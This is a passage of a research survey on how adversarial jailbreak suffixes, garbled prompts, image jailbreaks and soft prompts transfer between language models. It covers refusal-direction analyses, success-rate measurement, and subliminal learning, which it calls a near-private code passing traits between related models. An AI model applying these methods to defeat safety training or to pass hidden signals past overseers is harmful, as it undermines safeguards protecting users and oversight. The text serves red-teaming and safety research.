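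A third option is to count a request as a success if at least one attempt works, which raises the rate, as the ten runs per sentence did for Wang and colleagues. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts, each with probability p, as

1 − (1 − p)^K

One of their examples is a study by Huang and colleagues, who reported a success rate of 89% for their method on Llama 2 13B and 31% for GCG. Their method picked the most promising of 392 answers to each request, while GCG got a single answer. With 392 attempts, even a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The two percentages therefore don't show which method is better.

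On GPT-4, different strings tended to work on the same requests, so trying more of them helped less than it would have if their successes had been independent. One string from the 2023 study worked on 34.5% of requests and another on 29.1%. With independent successes, at least one of these two would have worked on 1 − 0.655 × 0.709 = 54% of requests, but all the strings together reached only 46.9%.

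Rates also depend on who or what judges an answer harmful. Zou and colleagues used a list of phrases typical of refusals and counted an answer as a success if it contained none of them. This method can miscount an answer when the model neither refuses nor complies. In an example from Meade and colleagues, a Starling model received a request for shoplifting advice with a nonsense string added. It replied with a guide to avoiding theft, which recommended planning ahead and making a shopping list. The printed part of the reply contains no refusal and no help with stealing.

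Chouldechova and colleagues express the problem as

measured rate = h × r + f × (1 − r)

where r is the true share of harmful answers, h the share of harmful answers that the judge recognises, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly counts as harmful. If a target never complies and f is 5%, the measured rate is 5%, and a reader may take this for weak transfer. Errors can also create a difference between two targets. In one of their examples, two models each comply half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on each model.

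Nonsense strings may make this worse. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that confusing input could make a model give confused answers that a judge mistakes for compliance. Subtracting the compliance rate measured without a string doesn't remove these errors, because they occur only when a string is present.

### The refusal direction

None of this explains what a string does to a model when it works. Part of the answer comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They collected a model's activations at the end of many harmful and many harmless requests, and averaged each group. The refusal direction is the difference:

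v = average activations on harmful requests − average activations on harmless requests

Changing the activations along this direction changes the model's behavior, so the direction is more than a statistical summary. The model refused harmless requests when the researchers added v during its computation, and complied with harmful ones when they removed v.

Arditi and colleagues then examined one optimised string that worked on Qwen 1.8B Chat, a small open model. They ran 128 harmful requests three times each: alone, with the optimised string, and with a fresh random string of the same length. The activations pointed strongly along the refusal direction when the request was alone or with a random string. With the optimised string, they looked much like the activations for harmless requests. The random strings show that adding just any nonsense doesn't have this effect, but the result covers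 only one optimised string on one model.

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) used the refusal direction to study why some strings work more widely than others. They defined three measures. Here, a denotes the activations on a harmful request alone, and a′ denotes the activations on the same request with a string.

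- Refusal connectivity is a · v. It measures how strongly the request activates the refusal direction before anyone adds a string.
- Suffix push is a · v − a′ · v. It measures how far the string moves the activations away from refusal.
- Orthogonal shift is the distance between a and a′ after removing the part of each that lies along v. It measures how much else the string changes.

An invented example illustrates these measures with two numbers in place of thousands. If the average activations are (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones, then v is the difference, (2, 0). A request with activations a = (3, 2) has a refusal connectivity of 3 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 6. Adding a string changes the activations to a′ = (1, 3), which lowers the refusal connectivity to 1 × 2 + 3 × 0 = 2, so the suffix push is 6 − 2 = 4. Because v is zero in the second position, the orthogonal shift is the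 change in the second number, 3 − 2 = 1.

### A hundred strings for each of a hundred requests

Ball and colleagues used four open safety-trained models, Qwen 2.5 3B, Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each model, they ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, which gave 10,000 strings. They then tried each string on the other 99 requests, for a total of 990,000 combinations per model. They used another open model, Llama 3 70B, to judge the answers, and a research assistant who checked 2,000 of its judgments agreed with 98.65% of them.

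Most of this experiment tests transfer between requests on one model, not between models. It is still relevant because a string that works on only one request is unlikely to be much use on another model, and the same measures apply to both kinds of transfer.

Strings worked for the widest range of requests on Qwen and the narrowest on Llama 3.2, with Vicuna and Llama 2 in between. A simple divide between preference optimisation and fine-tuning doesn't explain this order. Qwen had gone through preference optimisation and Vicuna had not, yet Qwen was the easier target for its own strings.

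Some requests were vulnerable to many strings. Some strings worked on many requests, and a string could fail on the request the search had made it for but succeed on others. Ball and colleagues tested whether a string carries over to requests that resemble the original one. They measured how similar each pair of requests was in meaning, using both the model's own activations and a separate program that compares sentences.

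Similarity between the new request and the old one raised the chance of success only slightly. It explained at most 4.8% of the variance in outcomes, in Qwen, and practically none in Vicuna. When the analysis also allowed for some requests being easier and some strings being stronger in general, the analysis explained between 61% and 79% of the variance. The particular string and request therefore matter much more than similarity.

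The researchers then asked which measures predict success, using a logistic regression. This method models the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = b₀ + b₁ × connectivity + b₂ × push + b₃ × shift + further terms

The further terms let the measures influence one another and give each request and string its own general level. Each measure is in units of its standard deviation, its typical spread in the data, so the coefficients are comparable. A positive coefficient means success becomes more likely as the measure rises.

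| | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Variance explained by the measures | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |

Suffix push has the largest coefficient in every model except Vicuna, where refusal connectivity has a larger one. For Qwen, raising the push by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by e^3.05, or about 21. A string with a 1% chance of working on a request would then have about an 18% chance. For Llama 3.2, the same increase multiplies the odds by only 2.9, which would raise a 1% chance to about 3%.

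Requests that activate the refusal direction more strongly are harder to get past a model, so refusal connectivity has the expected negative sign. When Ball and colleagues analyzed each measure separately, however, connectivity had a significant effect only in Vicuna. This is probably because requests that start higher on the refusal direction can move further down it, and so tend to receive a larger push. Their disadvantage then appears only when the analysis compares requests that received the same push.

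When the researchers considered the orthogonal shift alone, it was associated with more success in all four models. When they included the other measures, its effect was small, positive in two models and negative in two. Strings that move activations far from refusal also tend to change them in other ways, and the move away from refusal seems to matter most.

The push explains only so much, because it depends on the target's activations with the string already in place, just before the model starts its answer. By then the string has already had much of its effect, and a model whose activations no longer point towards refusal will tend to comply. The finding describes how strings succeed, but it doesn't show in advance which strings will work that way on a new model. Measuring the push also requires white-box access to the target.

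The study tested transfer between one pair of models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen, with 9,900 combinations in each direction. Strings from Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than strings from Qwen did on Llama 3.2, which was much harder to get past. Ball and colleagues describe this as transfer from a more aligned model to a less aligned one. But both models had gone through preference optimisation, and the paper's list of training methods doesn't show that Llama 3.2 had the stronger safety training.

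That difference alone could produce the asymmetry. Qwen was an easy target even for its own strings, and Llama 3.2 was a hard one, so strings from any source might do better on Qwen. The Pythia models had the same problem, since the smallest one was an easy target for garbled prompts from every source. Finding out whether Llama 3.2 produces better strings would require trying its strings and those of several other models on Qwen.

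For strings transferred from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, the regression results were similar to those within a single model. A larger push away from refusal raised the odds of success by a factor of about 3.8 per standard deviation, and higher refusal connectivity lowered them. From Qwen to Llama 3.2, there were too few successes for any measure to have a significant effect. One pair of models isn't enough to show which kinds of models strings transfer between easily, but *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports that, among 20 open models, prompts that defeat refusals transferred better between models with more similar activations.

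## Why changes to text can transfer when changes to internal activations do not

Optimised text sometimes carries over from one model to another, as it did from Vicuna to GPT-3.5, but optimised images almost never have. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 40 open vision-language models, which take a picture and some text and reply in text. In these models, a vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, a connector converts the lists to the width of the language model's embeddings, and the language model processes them along with the text.

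Researchers adjusted the pixels of a picture until a vision-language model complied with harmful requests. This worked on every model they attacked, but the same pictures had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same vision encoder or the same language model. Pictures optimised on eight models at once worked on all eight but failed on the rest.

Images transferred only between near-copies. Four models had started out identical and had overlapping training data. An image optimised on one of them raised the others' score for harmful answers, as rated by Claude 3 Opus, from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The score on the source model was 87.5%. When an image was optimised on eight near-copies, the score on a ninth came close to the maximum. But images didn't transfer to a near-copy whose connector had first been trained on its own. Schaeffer and colleagues mostly failed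 to find transferable images despite serious efforts, but they don't claim that such images are impossible.

One suggested explanation is that a search over pictures has too many options. There are around 10^100 possible strings of 20 tokens but about 10^2,000,000 possible pictures of the size tested, so a search can easily find a picture that exploits the peculiarities of its source model. This can't be the whole explanation, because altered pictures do transfer between ordinary image classifiers. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes that transfer depends on whether a change affects the input or the model's internal representation of it.

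### Two networks with the same behaviour

Their argument starts with a very simple network. A function φ turns an input x into a representation, which is a list of H numbers, and a list of weights w turns the representation into an output:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

A second network gives the same output for every input but stores its representations differently. Let Q be an invertible matrix, which is a way of mixing the numbers in a list that another matrix, Q⁻¹, can undo. The second network uses

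φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w̃ = Qᵀw

where Qᵀ is Q with its rows and columns swapped. Since (Qᵀa) · b = a · (Qb) for any lists a and b, its output is

f̃(x) = (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · (QQ⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x) = f(x)

If two networks give the same output for every input, any change to the input x has the same effect on both, regardless of how someone found the change.

Now leave the input alone and add a list δ to the representation. The first network's output changes by w · δ. The second network's output becomes

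(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x) + δ) = f(x) + w · (Qδ)

The effect is the same only if w · (Qδ) = w · δ.

For example, if w = (1, 0) and φ(x) = (3, 2), the first network's output is 3. Let Q be the 90-degree rotation that turns (a, b) into (−b, a). Applying the inverse of Q to both vectors gives the second network w̃ = (0, −1) and φ̃(x) = (2, −3), and its output is also 3.

- If a change to the input moves φ to (5, 1), it moves φ̃ to (1, −5), and both outputs rise to 5.
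- If δ = (1, 0) is added to each representation, the first output rises to 4. The second network's representation becomes (3, −3), and its output is still 3.

The effect vanishes because the second network's output depends on a different number in the list.

Gupta and colleagues also state the condition as wᵀQ = w, but a particular δ can transfer without meeting it. The condition is necessary only if every possible δ must transfer. In this example, δ = (1, −1) raises both outputs by 1, and a search with access to both networks could easily find it.

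### A random rotation in 4,096 dimensions

For a change of limited length, the largest effect on the first network comes from a δ that points along w. The share of this effect that survives in the second network is

R = w · (Qw) / (w · w)

which is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. If Q is a random rotation (or reflection), Qw points in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to any given one, and the average size of R is approximately √(2/(πH)).

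Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B both have representations of 4,096 numbers. For H = 4,096 the formula gives 0.012, so the transferred effect is on average about 1.2% of the original. In two dimensions the average would be 64%. The chance that R has a size of at least t is no more than

2 × e^(−(H − 1)t²/2)

For t = 0.1 this is 2 × e^(−20.5), or less than 3 in a billion. Making δ 80 times larger would restore the transferred effect's average size, but the effect would still push the target the wrong way half the time.

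(Gupta and colleagues write that the harm falls exponentially as H grows. That is true of the chance of a large effect. The average effect falls more slowly, halving whenever H quadruples.)

The same geometry could explain the pictures optimised on eight models. Eight random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a single δ can point partly along all of them and have about 35% (1/√8) of the maximum effect on each. Its effect on a ninth model would still be only about 1.2% of the maximum.

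Trained networks don't differ by random rotations, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, so the calculation gives no forecast for real models.

### Ten image classifiers

The experiment closest to the proof used ten copies of ResNet18, a standard image classifier. They had the same design and training pictures, from the CIFAR-10 collection, and differed only in the random seed. All reached about 95% accuracy. Gupta and colleagues took 20 pictures from one category and searched for a single change that would make a network assign them to another category. They applied the change either to the pixels or to the activations at one of four layers.

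Pixel changes found on some networks worked about as well, or slightly less well, on others. Activation changes worked on the networks where they were found but rarely on others. Activation changes at the first layer transferred best, possibly because the networks have diverged least there. Neither making the changes larger nor searching for them on up to seven networks at once improved transfer.

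The pixel changes may have been large enough to see. The limits on how far each pixel value could move ranged from 0.25 to 1, and if the values ran from 0 to 1, even the lowest limit would allow a visible change. Such a change could transfer because it makes the picture look like the other category. A 2026 version of the paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, reports that changes to activations also failed to transfer between classifiers trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

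### Soft prompts

A language model first represents text as embeddings. A soft prompt is a list of embeddings that training can set to any values, so they needn't belong to any token. Users therefore can't type a soft prompt, and using one requires access to the model's internals.

Gupta and colleagues trained soft prompts to weaken refusals in eight open language models. A soft prompt must have the same width as the target model's embeddings, so they sorted the models into three groups by width, each with models from different families. They made five soft prompts for each model and tried them on the others in its group. Most of the prompts did not make the other models' answers more harmful.

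This evidence is weaker than it looks. The soft prompts varied greatly in how well they worked even on their source models, and a failed prompt has no effect to carry over. The researchers also did not test optimised text on the same eight models, relying instead on results that Zou and colleagues published in 2023 for other models. Optimised text might have failed on these eight as well, since it often failed to transfer in Meade and colleagues' tests on 13 open models.

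Soft prompts did transfer between closely related models. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 3 billion weights on three datasets and saved copies during training. Soft prompts transferred between these copies and often worked as well as they did on the copy they were trained on.

The models' activations on 100 texts were compared in two ways. Cosine similarity compares two lists of activations number by number. It is 1 if the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) measures whether texts with similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other, and is 1 for a perfect match.

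| Pair of models | Cosine similarity | CKA | Did soft prompts transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one Llama model | above 0.9 | above 0.99 | consistently |
| Independently developed models | below 0.05 | about 0.4 to 0.99 | rarely |

Rotating a model's representations leaves the CKA unchanged but can reduce the cosine similarity to nearly zero. An independent pair with a high CKA therefore resembles the two networks in the proof, which have the same relations between inputs but different coordinates. For soft prompts the cosine similarity is the relevant measure. If models come to resemble one another only in CKA, soft prompts will still fail. (The CKA values may be too high, because the formula in the paper leaves out the usual step of subtracting each model's average activations.)

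The copies are also alike in their weights and behaviour, so the experiment can't show that aligned representations alone made the difference. A cleaner test would be to reorder one model's internal numbers and adjust its weights so that every output stays the same. Text would have the same effect on both versions, but the theory predicts that a soft prompt copied over unchanged would fail. Gupta and colleagues mention random reordering only as a possible defence.

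Research on harmless tasks had already found that soft prompts are hard to transfer between models. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023) describes text prompts as portable and soft prompts as tied to one model, because models differ in their widths and representations. In the proof, translating the change would solve this problem, since adding Q⁻¹δ to the second network's representation has the same effect as adding δ to the first's. In the two-number example, Q⁻¹δ is (0, −1), and adding it raises the second output from 3 to 4 as intended.

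Su, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing*, tried to learn such a translation. They trained a small network, a projector, to convert soft prompts for RoBERTa-large into soft prompts for T5-XXL, a much larger model. One version learned from reviews of laptops and another from MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows T5-XXL's accuracy on other tasks:

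| Task | Soft prompt trained on T5 | Random soft prompt | Projector trained on laptop reviews | Projector trained on MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 96.5% | 49.7% | 82.9% | 49.7% |
| SST-2 film reviews | 97.4% | 49.0% | 89.3% | 48.8% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 93.4% | 31.9% | 33.6% | 88.2% |

Each projector restored much of the accuracy on tasks like the one it was trained on, but hardly any on other tasks. A general translation between the two models would have helped with both kinds of task. The projectors may instead have learned to produce one good prompt for their own type of task, whatever the input. Giving them random soft prompts to convert would test this.

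*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports slight transfer without translation. The researchers trained soft prompts that help Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, find objects in unusual pictures such as aerial photographs, then loaded them unchanged into the newer Qwen3.5-9B. The newer model's average score rose by 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 4 points for the original model. The results come from single runs, and the researchers treat differences of less than about 1 point on any one set of pictures as ties. Even if the gain is real, the two models belong to the same family, so their embeddings may be partly aligned.

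### Text and pictures in the same models

Gupta and colleagues also tried text on vision-language models from the suite in which pictures had failed. They used GCG to optimise strings on two models at a time, then tested them on 14 others without any picture. Even a single string's success rate could range from 0% to 100% across models. Strings tended to transfer better between models built on the same language model, while the choice of vision encoder made little difference.

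Without a picture, this is a test of transfer between language models, some of which were nearly the same. Building a vision-language model can also undo some of the language model's safety training, which would make it easier for text to transfer. However, the pictures failed to transfer even to similarly weakened models, so the contrast between text and pictures remains.

It is less obvious why a picture should count as a change to a representation, since its pixels are part of the input. If two vision-language models behaved identically, the proof would predict that pictures transfer perfectly too. Gupta and colleagues reply that text is the language model's real input, and that a picture reaches it only as numbers from a connector, which differ from model to model. Their reply is an analogy and doesn't follow from the proof. A simpler description is that the models respond differently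 to strange pictures, so the assumption of identical behaviour fails.

There is good evidence that the connector causes the difference. For the same ordinary photographs, no two models had similar activations just after the connector, although models built on the same language model had similar activations again by the last layer. Gupta and colleagues then optimised the connector's output directly instead of the pixels, and these changes did transfer. The failed transfer to the near-copy whose connector was trained separately also fits this explanation. Optimising the output doesn't produce a picture that transfers, because the same picture leads to different connector output in each model.

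The account is less convincing for models that process pictures and text together from the start, without a separate connector. Rando and colleagues (2024) found that pictures also transfer poorly between such models. Gupta and colleagues suspect that these models also represent pictures differently, but they did not test this.

Some researchers have found pictures that transfer between models. Gupta and colleagues say those pictures had recognisable content, caused toxic output in general, or were designed to produce one particular answer, whereas their own pictures had to make a model comply with many different requests. They don't know which of these differences matters most.

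### Text found with gradients

GCG depends on gradients from inside the source model, but the target receives only text. Optimised strings are therefore changes to the input.

The "secret language" search by Wang and colleagues first adjusts a blend of tokens, which changes the representation, and then picks a single token, which changes the input. Any effect that depended on the exact blend is lost in the second step, so only the chosen token's effect can transfer.

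The proof shows that a string found with one model's gradients can work on a model with different internals, which answers one objection to the claim about GPT-3 and ChatGPT. It gives no reason to expect that the string will work, because it assumes two networks with the same output for every input. The source models in that study were very different from GPT-3. RoBERTa had learned to pick an answer out of a passage, while GPT-3 wrote its answers without a passage, so no matrix Q relates the two.

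Even models that respond similarly to ordinary text may respond differently to garbled strings, which are unlike most of their training data. A search makes this more likely, because it selects strings for their effect on the source model and so favours those that depend on that model's quirks. Many pairs of models also have different tokenizers, although the 2026 version of the paper describes text as entering through a shared one.

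Whether a change to text transfers also depends on the kind of text. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* reports that prompts asking a model to play a persona transferred far more often than prompts written in cipher. Both are changes to the input, so the distinction between inputs and representations can't explain the difference.

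## Which explanations of transfer fit the experiments

Two models with different internals can respond to the same text in the same way, but it is less obvious why they should when the text is gibberish. There are at least five possible explanations. These are the experiments that they have to fit:

| Experiment | Source | Target | Kind of hidden meaning | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
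| Garbled words for pictures | none (found by querying the target) | DALL-E 2 (2022) | garbled text produces a consistent subject | none | birds, bugs and vegetables, without success rates |
| Word swaps, open models | DistilBERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa | the same three (2023) | output stays the same | none for swaps moved between models | usually unchanged |
| Word swaps, closed models | GPT-2, RoBERTa | GPT-3 and ChatGPT (2023, versions not given) | output stays the same | none | 4 of 6 published answers unchanged on each |
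| Prompts for facts | BERT-base | 15 open models, including the source (2023) | garbled prompt gets the right answer | human prompts; commonest answer | 26.87% correct; commonest answer 26.91% |
| Evil twins | Vicuna-7B v1.5 | 13 others, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro (2024) | garbled prompt gets the right answer | same prompts on the source | top rating for 36 to 75 of 100; source 71 |
| Text that translates back | Mistral-7B v0.1, Vicuna-7B v1.5 | Llama 3, Gemma 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o (2025) | content survives garbling | original words, shuffled | 80% against 54% on facts; 54% against 27% on maths |
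| Strings against refusals, closed models | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (March 2023), PaLM 2, Claude 2 | behaviour changes | request without a string | 32–35% complied on the first three, 0% on Claude 2 |
| Strings against refusals, open models | Vicuna, Guanaco | 13 open chat models (2025) | behaviour changes | request without a string | clear effect on some, near zero on six |

The explanations can be true together, and different rows may need different ones.

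### Readable words and word parts

If a string works because it still contains readable pieces, it should still work without the strange tokens, and a string with nothing readable should not transfer. Transfer should also depend more on how well the target model can repair damaged text than on how closely it resembles the source model.

The best evidence comes from searches that barred certain tokens. Duan and colleagues got much worse results when they barred the original words. Melamed and colleagues instead barred odd tokens, cutting Vicuna's vocabulary from 32,000 tokens to the roughly 17,000 that occur in a collection of English text. Prompts from this restricted search were closer to the original than the unrestricted ones in 56% of comparisons, which is not a significant difference. So evil twins seem to work without stray symbols and foreign word pieces, at least on Vicuna.

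Melamed and colleagues nevertheless thought their results contradicted this explanation, because replacing single tokens with a placeholder had generally affected garbled prompts more than ordinary ones. But the later deletion tests on Pythia showed that some tokens could be removed without any loss.

Readable text can also become too short to transfer. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut prompts with worked examples down to what one model needed, then tested the shortened prompts on other models. Five other models averaged 96.7% accuracy with prompts shortened for Gemma 2 9B, but very short prompts did not give other models enough information.

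The strings that weaken refusals fit this explanation worst, because the requests they accompany don't need repair. Parts of these strings might work as instructions, but the experiments in the table didn't test for that.

To settle which explanation fits garbled prompts, researchers could change the readable part as well as replacing the strange tokens with random ones. For example, they could change only "stars" to "suns" in "Produ bundculestukcation of stars efect". If GPT-4 still explains how stars form, its answer depends on the word's meaning rather than the exact token.

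### Similar training text and fragile features

Gupta and colleagues start from the idea that networks trained on similar data for similar goals learn similar input-output behaviour, even if their representations differ. That would explain why models agree about ordinary text. Explaining agreement about gibberish takes another step, and a well-known study of image classifiers suggests one.

Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that training data contain patterns that predict the right label but break under tiny changes. Let y be the correct label, +1 or −1, and let f(x) be the strength of some pattern in picture x, scaled to average zero. The two quantities that matter are

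usefulness = average of y × f(x)

robust usefulness = average of the lowest y × f(x + δ) that any permitted change δ can produce

A fragile feature has positive usefulness, but its robust usefulness is zero or less. For example, if y × f(x) averages 0.3 and an invisible change can lower it by 0.5, the feature's usefulness is 0.3 and its robust usefulness is −0.2. The feature helps on ordinary pictures, so training on them favors networks that use it. A change that reverses the feature will fool every network that relies on it.

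To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures until a network misclassified them, then labeled each picture with the network's wrong answer. A picture that still looked like a dog might be labeled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures classified unaltered pictures far better than chance. The alterations must therefore have contained features that also occur in pictures of real cats.

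Duan and colleagues echo that title in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, and they also trained models on garbled data and tested them on ordinary data. But the experiments are only loosely similar, because what people could see in the picture experiment contradicted the label, whereas many of the garbled instructions still contained readable words that matched the answer. Those words are not fragile features, and they could explain most of the models' performance on ordinary data.

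If shared training text causes transfer, strings should transfer easily between models trained on much of the same text, even if the models differ in design. *RLPrompt* (2022) gives the best support for this. Its prompts, which a program found by trial and error without gradients, transferred between RoBERTa and GPT-2 in both directions. RoBERTa learned to fill in blanks and GPT-2 to continue text, but their training data overlap considerably. However, the two models also use almost the same vocabulary, so they split a string into much the same tokens, which could explain the transfer equally well.

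The Pythia experiment fits the shared-training-text explanation less well. The models were trained on identical text, but garbled prompts from the smallest model did much worse on the largest model than the largest model's own prompts, so identical training text is evidently not enough for prompts to transfer well.

To test these explanations properly, researchers would train models of the same size and design, varying the training text and the tokenizer separately. They would then search for garbled prompts on each model and try them on all the others. To isolate fragile features, they should use prompts whose readable words suggest one topic but which make the source model write about another. If those prompts also made other models write about the second topic, the readable words could not explain the transfer.

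### Training on the target's answers

Vicuna may have learned some of ChatGPT's odd responses by training on its answers, which would make Vicuna a good surrogate for OpenAI's models in particular. If so, strings found using Vicuna should work better on OpenAI's models than on equally well-trained models from other companies.

This explanation predicts the gap between GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 in the refusal experiments. PaLM 2 fits it less well, because it complied almost as often as GPT-3.5 even though Vicuna had not learned from PaLM 2's answers. However, PaLM 2's compliance was counted more generously. The evil twins results also fit less well, because Gemini Pro did at least as well as GPT-3.5.

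The evil-twin ratings also allow a rough check of whether learning from a common teacher helps transfer. OpenHermes-2.5 and OpenHermes-13B both learned mostly from text that GPT-4 generated. OpenHermes-2.5 got 71 top ratings, compared with 53 for mistral-tiny, which comes from much the same base model. But OpenHermes-13B got 53, compared with 64 for Llama 2 13B Chat, which comes from the same base model. Learning from OpenAI's models seems to have helped in the first case but not in the second. GPT-4 was also the judge, and it may prefer answers that sound like its own.

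A cleaner experiment would take two copies of one base model and train them on the same questions, copy A with GPT-4's answers and copy B with Claude's. The researchers would search for strings on each copy and try them on both closed models. The quantity to calculate is

(A on GPT-4 − A on Claude) − (B on GPT-4 − B on Claude)

where each term is a success rate. The subtraction cancels out any general advantage of one source or weakness of one target. A clearly positive result would mean that training on a model's answers makes a better surrogate for that model.

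### Converging representations

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that models' representations converge as the models grow and learn more tasks, because all of them are modelling the same world. On this view, larger models are more alike in which inputs they represent as similar, even when they learned from different data. Transfer should then improve as the source and target models both get larger.

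The strongest evidence that shared representations explain transfer is a correlation. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* found that jailbreak prompts transferred more easily between models with similar activations. Such models also tend to have similar training, which could explain the transfer instead.

The effect of scale is harder to find. Among the Pythia models, prompts moved between 410M and 1.4B lose an average of 3.0 compared with the target model's own prompts, and those moved between 1.4B and 6.9B lose 2.9. If representations converged over this range, the convergence had no visible effect on transfer.

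*RLPrompt* reports that prompts from small models did as well or better on large ones, while prompts from large models did much worse on small ones. But it measured accuracy, and a larger model may be more accurate with almost any prompt. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* also used accuracy when it tested prompts from GPT-2 Large on models with up to 6.7 billion weights. The Pythia figures avoid this problem by comparing each imported prompt with the target model's own prompt.

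Recent models still respond differently to the same prompt. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested optimised prompts on 559 chess puzzles. Four models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, improved significantly with prompts made for other models. But the prompt made for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, which helped its own model more than any other prompt helped its own, made five of the seven other models worse.

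*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) gives a reason for caution about the hypothesis. Researchers compared models' outputs and their attributions, which estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Structured prompts made the outputs more alike, but the attributions remained dissimilar. Models can therefore agree on the answer while relying on different parts of the text, so an odd string may disturb only one of them. Prompts optimised for one model also lowered the accuracy of others by 1.4 points on average.

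Critics can also question the measurements. In the original study, the similarity between language and vision models rose with ability but reached only 0.16 on a scale that ends at 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the rest was noise or real disagreement. Other measures err in the opposite direction. Two sets of purely random activations, with 4,096 numbers for each of 100 texts, have an expected CKA of about

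4,096 / (4,096 + 100) = 0.98

in its uncorrected form, although they have nothing in common. Real activations vary along fewer directions, which reduces the bias, but a high score from a small sample is still weak evidence of convergence.

A useful test would compare pairs of models that agree equally often on ordinary questions but differ in how similar their activations are. If convergence causes transfer, strings should transfer more often within the pairs with similar activations. If only behaviour matters, the transfer rate should be the same in both groups.

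### Easy targets

Transfer may depend mostly on the target model, either because the swapped word doesn't affect its output or because its safety training is weak. If so, the choice of source model should hardly matter. Random tokens should work about as well as optimised ones in the word swaps, and strings from any successful search should work on models with weak safety training.

This explanation fits the word-swap results best, because RoBERTa kept its answer more often after other models' swaps than after its own. It also fits much of the refusal data, because strings from many sources overcame Koala's refusals easily but had little success against Llama 2's.

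Weak training explains the text that translates back least well, because that text beat the shuffled originals on all five models not used in the search. Weak training also can't by itself explain the optimised string's effect on Qwen 1.8B, because random strings did not have the same effect.

The way to separate the contributions of source and target is to try strings from every source on every target, with random strings as one of the "sources". Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, analysed a related kind of transfer in this way. They studied preferences that pass from a teacher to a student through training data, using copies of small models saved at thirteen points in their training. Apart from a correction for copies saved close together, their formula is

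transfer from i to j ≈ a_i × b_j

where a_i describes how well copy i passes on a preference and b_j how readily copy j picks it up. It explained about 95–98% of the variation in the Pythia experiments.

The a_i differed, so the target alone did not determine the outcome. One early copy of Pythia-160M was a better teacher than student, so weak transfer within a single model could come from either role. The same analysis for garbled prompts would show how much of their transfer comes from easy targets, though it could not explain the rest.

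### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered the effect that Tang and colleagues were studying, and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers tell a teacher model to love cats, for example, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers, and a filter removes everything except numbers. A student model trains on the filtered lists without seeing the instruction. It may then name cats as its favourite animal more often than before.

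In the original experiments, transfer from teacher to student worked when the two shared a base model, but not across model families. This is the closest thing in this literature to a private code, because people can't read the signal and it mainly affects closely related models.

A very simple model shows why a shared start helps. Let the output be w · x, and suppose that loving cats changes the teacher's weights by Δ. If the student starts from the same w, its error on a number list x is Δ · x. One training step of size η moves its weights by η(Δ · x)x, and the movement towards the teacher's trait is

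η(Δ · x)²

This is never negative, whatever the list is about. Now let the two base models differ by D. The movement becomes

η[(Δ · x)² + (D · x)(Δ · x)]

If Δ · x is 0.1 and D · x is −2, the bracket is 0.01 − 0.2 = −0.19, so this step moves the student away from the trait. When D, the difference between the base models, is large, it outweighs the signal.

The theory doesn't strictly require the teacher and student to share a base model, and Tang and colleagues found transfer without one. They compared students trained on number lists from biased teachers with control students trained on lists from unbiased models. The table gives the share of students that were more likely than any control to name the teacher's animal, and the median rise in probability among those students.

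| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, which differ in design | 14% | 2.5 points |

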